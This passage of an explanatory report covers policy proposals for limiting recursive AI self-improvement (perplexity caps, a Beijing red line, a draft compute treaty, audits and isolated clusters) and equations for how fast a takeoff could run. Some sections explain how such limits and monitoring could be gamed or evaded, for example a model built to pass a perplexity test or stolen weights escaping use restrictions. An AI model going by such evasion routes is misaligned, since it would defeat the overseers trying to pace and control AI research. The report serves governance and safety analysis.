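where the loss is the average per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity. The limit would stay until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

This rule is attractive to anyone worried about self-improvement because it stops a company from training the better model whether people or AI did the research. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses advances made outside pretraining. Those advances could be large, since some agents in the scaffold experiments more than doubled their scores on coding tests without further pretraining.

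Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think limiting perplexity would be good but worse than other options. They object that companies could game the limit, since somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might pass a crude perplexity test while being very good at research. They still think the limit would be harder to game than a rule requiring a company to write a convincing argument that its model is safe.

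### Red lines and treaties

Scientists from China and the West agreed on a red line at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, also applied this to building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model couldn't avoid the rule by designing a successor instead of changing its own code.

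The red line's requirement for human approval is easy to meet. An employee who asks a model for training code and then runs it has approved the work and helped with it. A company could automate nearly all its research this way without crossing the line, as long as a person occasionally approved a step. The red line also didn't provide for inspections or penalties.

In September 2026 a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asks for international management of AI risk. Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, in *We must pressure AI companies*. He welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies can't manage the risks alone but wanted more. Following Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, he asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers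 learn how to make it safe. He also called for investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States, and warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability in return for cooperation.

Brakel's demand would end when the research is done, but he doesn't set a test for that or say who would apply it. Many calls for a temporary halt have the same problem. Without an agreed test, people can always dispute whether the research is finished.

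GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) is closer to a menu for officials. Alan Chan and his many co-authors, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, want governments to find out what is going on first. Companies would report how much of their AI R&D is automated, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, while embedded auditors watched from inside. Governments could then:

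- set a speed limit on the growth of capabilities
- make further development depend on concrete safety requirements
- monitor high-stakes experiments, with the option of shutting them down
- confine AI R&D to secure, isolated computers, including ones cut off from outside networks

Most of these would slow or contain the loop without banning it. Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop verification tools before they need them. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

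The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 that goes much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is probably less than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would be monitored. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on more efficient training. These limits would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The institute admits that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

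### Rivals and thieves

The usual objection to such rules is that somebody else won't comply. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made the case for Anthropic's position with illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the rival will carry on regardless, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by stopping. But every company can make this argument. OpenAI's managers could reverse the percentages and reach the same conclusion about themselves, and then nobody would slow down.

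An agreement or law covering every American company would remove that excuse between them. Competition with China is harder to address. Amodei estimates that American models are, with rare exceptions, at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this leaves room for reasonable precautions, especially since the United States can also restrain China's progress, for example by controlling chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

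Given Gould and Bostock's figure, the United States could probably impose a 60-day wait and stay ahead even if China ignored it, because a delay of about four months is shorter than its six-month lead. It could not stay ahead through a delay of several years if China ignored that too. The restrictions that one country can adopt alone are therefore too short for people who share Lifland's view of the problem, and any long enough to satisfy them would need China's agreement.

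Theft is a different problem because the thief can break the rule with the model it covers. Someone who copied the weights on the first day of a waiting period could use the model for AI research before its owner did. The thief would still need many chips to run it at scale, but restrictions on use cannot be enforced once the weights are stolen, so they all depend on good security. Anthropic used part of its delay to work on security, and Parekh reports that it now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

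### What inspectors could check

The other big objection is that AI research looks like ordinary programming. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a slow data program may be helping the safety team, the next training run, or both. Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the purpose of the research, which an outside inspector can't see.

Supporters of limits reply that inspectors can count chips and notice large training runs. They are right about the largest ones. Suppose an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Finishing a run of 10^26 operations in three months would then take:

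10^26 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 seconds × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000 chips

A data centre of that size draws tens of megawatts and is difficult to hide. Enforcing the draft treaty would be harder, because inspectors would have to find hidden clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips, and most governments have never had to look for anything similar. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, so leaving small clusters unmonitored seems fairly safe, but 1,600 could reach it in under three weeks.

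Monitoring large training runs also isn't enough to limit AI R&D. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used in training Gemini by proposing and testing code, without a frontier training run. AI agents doing this work run on the same chips as agents answering customers, so counting chips can't distinguish them. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute companies use for AI R&D to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safety. This cap would limit the total amount of research, whichever model did it. Someone, probably an embedded evaluator with access to the company's logs, would still have to check which jobs were research.

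Broad rules are easier to check than narrow ones. Under annawang's proposal, the company can't use a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing until the wait is over. An inspector with access to the company's servers could compare the fingerprints of the models running there with the auditor's list, without having to decide whether a given piece of programming was AI research. The company would lose the new model's help with all its other work during the wait. Safety testing would remain a loophole, but a much smaller one than an exemption for any work a programmer might describe as safety or security.

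Checking compliance with a ban on research ideas is even harder, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it on a small machine. The draft treaty relies on legal prohibitions and several overlapping kinds of verification, and acknowledges that advances in AI methods could make it less effective. Each advance that the ban failed to prevent would let the same chips train a better model, so a fixed limit on compute would permit more capable AI every year unless governments kept lowering the limit.

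## Equations for a feedback loop in AI research

Recursive self-improvement could speed up, hold steady or run down, and most attempts to work out which begin with one short equation.

### Growth that depends on the level already reached

Let *A* stand for how good AI is, on some numerical scale, and let d*A*/d*t* stand for the speed at which it rises. If the speed depends on the level AI has already reached, a simple way to write this is:

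d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the basic speed, and the exponent *r*, the returns parameter, controls how strongly the speed rises with *A*. At *r* = 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth, with *A* doubling at equal intervals. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the intervals shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. *A* therefore passes every finite level before a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

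The differences are very large. In this table, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, so every row starts at the same speed.

| *r* | Kind of growth | Time until *A* reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than a straight line | About 500,000 years |
| 0 | Straight line | 999 years |
| ½ | Quadratic | 61 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, with the vertical line at one year | Just under 1 year |

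The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to become literally infinite. An equation can fit well for a while and then fail, as an exponential does when a growing population runs out of food. But if that point is far above where AI starts, AI could improve a great deal before the equation failed.

The value of *r* also depends on how *A* is measured. In Ord's example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo rating scale. But the scale is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially if *A* is the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

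### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for research across a whole economy, and others have since applied it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for the fact that two people may unknowingly pursue the same idea and that a large team spends more of its time on coordination. With λ = 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers tend to pick the easy ones first. With β = 0.5 and a fixed staff, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% every time *A* doubles.

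A fixed staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones's explanation for the steady growth of real economies was that the number of researchers kept rising. AI could raise it much faster, because more efficient AI software amounts to a larger workforce. Suppose *A* measures how much research work the software does with each unit of compute, and *C* is the compute available. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*, and Jones's equation becomes:

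d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1−β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this becomes the first equation, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement adds AI labour but also makes the next improvement harder to find. The loop accelerates if the first effect is stronger, that is, if λ > β. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 87% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first.

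This describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Ord treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI cleverer. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more doubtful about its relevance, because infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably change very little. But even if each copy were capped at human ability, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed, the loop could still run just by adding copies.

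### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a very simple model of this kind in 1985, which Ord retells. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, say every two years. Suppose AI researchers take over the work behind that progress, and run on the computers they improve:

1. The first doubling takes two years.
2. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year.
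3. The third takes half a year, and so on.

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed would be infinite. In Jones's terms, this scenario assumes that no research is duplicated and that ideas never get harder to find, so λ = 1, β = 0 and *r* = 2.

The example depends on the whole cycle speeding up in step with the researchers. If each doubling took 50% more work than the last, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each took twice as much work as the last, every doubling would take two years and growth would be exponential, as it was before AI took over the research.

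The assumption also fails if part of the cycle, such as building a chip factory, can't be hurried. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Speed would then never become infinite, but computers would still become 4,096 times faster in the first year of monthly doublings.

### Loops that go round in steps

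The continuous equations assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice a laboratory trains a model, the model helps with research, and the benefit arrives with the next model. Ord asks what happens when the equations take these rounds into account. If *A*ₙ is the level after *n* rounds, then:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

The function *f* can be any rule for how much a system adds to its successor. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date, however steep the rule. For example, when *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the first five rounds give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* becomes infinite in a finite time only in the continuous equation with the same rule.

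A vertical line is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of round *n* its generation time, *T*ₙ, and proves that *A* has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. **The Zeno condition.** The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
2. **The boundlessness condition.** The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any date. If the second fails, *A* stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time, and *A* passes every level in that time.

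It isn't enough for generation times to approach zero. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on get as short as anyone likes, but their total still grows without limit. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2. Nor can a loop make up for slow rounds with bigger gains, as Ord shows with two imaginary loops:

- In the first, round *n* lasts 1/*n*, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The Zeno condition fails, so there is no singularity.
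- In the second, round *n* lasts 1/*n*^1.01, and each round adds only 1/*n*. Both conditions hold, so there is a singularity.

But if both start at *A* = 1, the first loop's level has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. The second loop's level is roughly 3 at about the same time. Whether growth has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how long a takeoff would last, because superintelligence is presumably a finite distance above AGI. Ord says that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers.

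The theorem is more useful as a warning about measurements. Suppose a company sees its AI improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the simple equation, faster-than-exponential growth requires *r* above 1, which implies a singularity. But Ord points out that if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which has no singularity. More generally, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about later growth, because fast growth at one level can make up for slow growth at another. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

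#### Four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can fall all the way to zero. A system can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. If each round improves *A* by a constant percentage and the rounds eventually reach a minimum length, he expects four phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do all the research, and *A* grows exponentially at a human pace.
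1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
2. Research is fully automated and the rounds have stopped getting shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
3. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Hardware, algorithms or a lack of training data might cap AI progress long before AI approached the limits of intelligence. In this picture, most of the worry about a fast takeoff concerns phases 1 and 2. The speed of phase 2 depends on how short each round of improvement can get and how much it adds.

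Burtsev finds a similar speed limit with a different model, in which an improvement takes some time to lead to better research. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to compare how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Gains amplify when the number is above 1. A small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each delay period, however much effort a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the gain can double at most once every six months.

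### When compute runs short

In Jones's equation, more AI researchers always means more progress, even if the laboratory gets no more chips. That may be badly wrong, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, a million AI researchers could choose and design those experiments much better than a hundred people could, but they couldn't run more than 100.

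*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes this in the equation through the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research effort. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, unlimited labour can at most double a laboratory's research effort with compute fixed.

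The condition for an explosion on fixed hardware changes accordingly:

| σ | What extra labour can do | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Replace compute | λ greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | Replace it in part | λ × labour's weight in research greater than β |
| Below 1 | Very little, once compute is the limit | β below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed group of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, the software loop almost certainly slows down unless somebody keeps adding chips.

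#### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards compute, it must be fairly easy to substitute compute for researchers. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion.

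They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, so the number of such experiments matters rather than the raw amount of compute. Models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they get extra experiments.

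The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of experiments as constant. The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, though 1 was well within the margin of error.

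The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn from small models. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

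Whitfill and Wu answer both points in their second version. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, but they also make the frontier model more advanced, so the number of *frontier-sized* experiments stays the same. Learning from small models gives a one-off multiple, which doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. That seems possible for a machine much cleverer than a person, but nobody has measured it.

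### Estimates of the returns to research

The loop accelerates when λ is greater than β, so researchers often estimate the ratio λ/β. Forethought describes it as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Many papers call this ratio *r* too, but it differs from the exponent in the first equation. When λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, for example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. Both exceed 1 only when λ is greater than β.

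Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates the threshold with a toy example of a laboratory. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months if this pattern continued. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

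To find the ratio for real software, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of their figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
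| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They give the most weight to computer vision, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It is the median improvement of 28% a year divided by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year.

Eth and Davidson then make two adjustments. These figures mostly leave out gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds, as well as new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, and each omission might double the ratio. Including them raises the best guess to about 1 to 4. But researchers made the past gains with a rapidly growing supply of chips, and may have been finding easy ideas at each new scale. With hardware fixed, the estimate falls to about 0.5 to 2. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but the range extends well below and above 1, and the adjustments are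 larger than the estimate's distance from 1.

Ho and Whitfill make a harsher correction for compute. They put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If σ is exactly 1, labour then has a weight of only one-third, so they divide every estimate by three, which brings all their central figures below 1. They also calculate the ratio from OpenAI's own growth. In the natural-logarithm units they use, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85:

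1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Dividing 0.96 by three to correct for compute gives about 0.3. If σ is above 1, however, the correction is unnecessary, and 0.96 is too close to the threshold to support a firm conclusion.

The inputs are hard to measure too. One method counts published papers on language, but language models use ideas from computer vision. The other counts staff and chips at a company that learns a lot from outside research. Ho and Whitfill think including academic work would probably raise the ratio, because academic research has grown more slowly. They also point out that Jones designed his equation for economies growing by a few percent a year. It has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that a sudden, huge increase in AI researchers would produce almost instant progress, even though real experiments take time.

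Burtsev shows that, because ideas flow between laboratories, a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even when every member is below it. Suppose there are two laboratories, and one unit of improvement at either leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.5 at the other. Neither would have a self-amplifying loop alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. A regulator that checked each laboratory separately could miss the loop.

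### Conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to avoid some of these problems by measuring each link in the loop. They ask whether AI progress would be in a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that better AI makes AI improve at a faster percentage rate even if the number of people and chips stays the same. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, because progress at a laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

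They describe each link by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength, and the condition is:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are each estimated to have roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double effective research effort, which works out to an increase of roughly 15% per point.

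The real figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even if it is right, the productivity gain is only about 9% per point. They conclude that AI progress is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration now, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

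That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With the same growth in effort, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

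In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (*Economics of recursive self-improvement*, July 2026). The 9% is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff already under way and hardly any evidence about next year.

#### Spurts and partial accelerations

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If AI can improve only one of two equally expensive parts of training, it can cut the total cost by at most half. The same limit applied when AlphaEvolve sped up a Gemini kernel. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, then slows until it can help with the rest.

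Compute can also limit how much a better algorithm helps. Evidence suggests that recent algorithmic progress benefits large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a laboratory with fixed hardware might discover algorithms good enough for a far more capable model but have to wait for the chips to train it. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. If they stopped getting new chips, they might look for different ones.

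An acceleration could also happen only in work that a computer can check, such as optimising code. That would not complete a takeoff unless it led to a method that helped in all kinds of work.

A slower loop runs through revenue: better AI earns more money, which its owner can spend on chips and data. This loop could push the total above the threshold even when the software loop falls short by itself, but it would be delayed by the time needed to build factories and power stations.

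### From a growth rate to a number of days

None of these equations contains a length of time until somebody supplies one. The ratio λ/β determines how each doubling compares with the last. If duplication is negligible, then:

Length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(β/λ − 1)

Forethought assumes the first doubling takes one month, guessing that millions of AI researchers would greatly speed up today's progress. With a ratio of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year even though each doubling takes longer than the last. With a ratio of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

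To turn this into a takeoff, one also has to know how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, and nobody does. If the answer were ten, the formula would give:

| λ/β | First doubling takes 30 days | First doubling takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.4 years | 26 years |
| 1 | 300 days | 4.9 years |
| 3 | 80 days | 1.3 years |

The length of a takeoff depends as much on the loop's starting speed as on the returns to research. A loop that starts fast but slows over time can reach a given level of capability sooner than one that starts slowly and grows at a constant exponential rate.

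Burtsev gets an even wider spread by varying only how strongly AI helps with research. He fixes the feedback delay at six months and places AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on his scale. The time from AGI to superintelligence falls from 72 years with no feedback to 11.8, 2.7 and then 0.45 years as the feedback gets stronger. He offers these as illustrations, not forecasts, because no one has directly measured the strength of the feedback.

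Limits on speed can matter just as much. In the fastest case in the table, the last few doublings take less than a day each, which is implausible if any of them involves training a large model. If every doubling took at least 15 days, the total would rise from 80 days to about 169.

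## How short each round of improvement can be, and the effect of a late start

A takeoff must last at least as long as its rounds of improvement, and companies now need far longer than the 15 days assumed above to pretrain a frontier model.

### How long each kind of round takes

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the delays in AI software, chip design and chip production. These estimates cover part of Ord's range, which runs from seconds to decades. Only some parts of each round would get shorter if the researchers thought faster.

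| What changes | Time for one round | What faster researchers could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds to write, hours to test | Almost everything | Running the tests |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Hours to days | Choosing data and methods | Computation |
| Weights, by pretraining | About three months in early 2025 | Preparation and debugging | Computation |
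| Training method, tested at scale | Hours to weeks | Designing the test, stopping it early | Waiting for free chips |
| Chip design | Weeks to start production, about a year to match the existing stock | Design work | Factory capacity |
| Data centre | Months to years | Planning | Construction and power supply |
| Chip factory | Years | Planning and design | Construction and specialised machines |
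| Way of printing chips | Decades | Theory and design | Physical experiments, then building the machines |

After an agent writes a new scaffold, it still has to test whether the scaffold is better than the old one. AIDE², the system that rewrote its own research agent, tried 99 rewrites in eight days, or about one every two hours. It kept only seven, which is about one improvement every 27 hours. Ord expects such loops to stop producing gains quickly if the model inside them never changes, and the scaffold experiments also suggest this.

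Fine-tuning can be nearly as quick. Davidson and colleagues think a developer could make and test some improvements to a finished model in a day, and the 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models took 17 hours on two chips. Large-scale reinforcement learning on a frontier model is a much bigger job. Ord most wants companies to report two generation times, the length of this reinforcement learning and the length of pretraining.

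#### Why pretraining runs have a natural limit

Epoch AI looked at 38 frontier language models and found that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. If that trend has held since early 2025, a run now takes about five months. Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, probably in 2027, because a company that starts later can use better algorithms and chips.

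The reasoning is simple enough to reproduce. Postponing the start of a run by a day costs a day of computation but makes all the remaining days slightly more productive. If productivity grows at a rate *g*, the two effects balance when the run lasts 1/*g*. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and progress in chips per dollar at 1.35, so:

*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year

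Longest useful run = 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If algorithms improved ten times as fast during a takeoff, *g* would be about 11.3 and the same formula would put the longest useful run at 32 days. Companies would shorten their runs because their methods would go out of date so quickly. A 32-day run on the same chips would use much less compute, so the better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

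#### Experiments and chips

How long it takes to test a research idea depends on how many chips the researchers can get. Suppose a final training run takes 90 days on a whole cluster, and a convincing test of an idea needs 1% of that computation. The test takes 22 hours on the whole cluster. On a twentieth of the cluster it takes 18 days, but 20 tests can run at once. Either way, the laboratory gets 20 results every 18 days, however quickly its researchers think of new ideas. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, so testing isn't a small part of the work.

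A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but the chips arrive gradually. Davidson and colleagues use the growth of Nvidia's sales as a rough guide and estimate that factories would need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. A company could get enough new chips for one large training run sooner by taking a bigger share of the output. Building a new factory takes years.

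### What happens when only some of the work gets faster

Suppose a company takes a year to produce each new generation of models, with nine months of thinking, coding and analysis followed by three months of training. If automated researchers do the first part 100 times as fast, that part takes less than three days, but each generation still takes 94 days, so progress is only about four times as fast. If the company also cuts training to ten days, each generation takes 13 days and progress is 29 times as fast.

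This example is too pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that each round adds no more than the last, but better researchers might get more out of every training run. It also assumes that the two stages happen in sequence, but companies continue their research while a model trains. This is partly why Lifland expects so little delay from Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow a whole takeoff. On its central assumptions, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If every new generation also needs retraining, the company must use a sixth doubling to halve training time, by training an equally good model with half the compute. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20%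 longer.

That result assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs for some time as research sped up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while training still takes 100 days. In that case, software at first doubles roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as in 2025.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with 30-day initial run | Months with 100-day initial run |
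|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

This model measures the time until capability becomes infinite, so superintelligence would arrive somewhat earlier. Forethought concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training still takes about three months when it begins. But the model leaves out better scaffolds and more efficient ways of running a trained AI. These improvements don't require retraining, so if they were very large, a takeoff could be much faster.

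### Fitting years of progress into a month or a week

Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds estimates the length of a takeoff as roughly the distance divided by the average speed. Suppose that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take five years at the rate of progress before AI took over the research. Covering that distance in a month would require progress to be 60 times as fast on average, and covering it in a week would require 260 times.

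| Assumed distance, at the old rate | Speed-up needed for a year | For a month | For a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 12 | 52 |
| 5 years | 5 | 60 | 260 |
| 10 years | 10 | 120 | 520 |

Nobody has measured the distance from AGI to superintelligence, so the figure used here is an assumption. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grew about tenfold a year, and a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took a thousandfold increase. Five years of growth at that rate would produce fewer than two such jumps. The bottom row, or a value beyond it, fits the view that AGI would still be three or four jumps from superintelligence.

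These speed-ups are also averages. If a 30-day takeoff spends its first three weeks at 30 times the old rate, it covers 630 days of progress. It then has to cover the other 1,195 days in nine days, at about 133 times the old rate. For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in their own productivity, and faster staff don't speed up research as a whole by the same factor.

Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the fastest conceivable progress is about 100 times the recent rate, with effective compute doubling every day or so. At that speed, five years of progress at the recent rate would take 18 days. A takeoff could therefore last only a week if it covered just under two years of such progress or less, or if it went faster than they consider conceivable. They call a takeoff of days or less "very unlikely", because compute is limited and training takes months.

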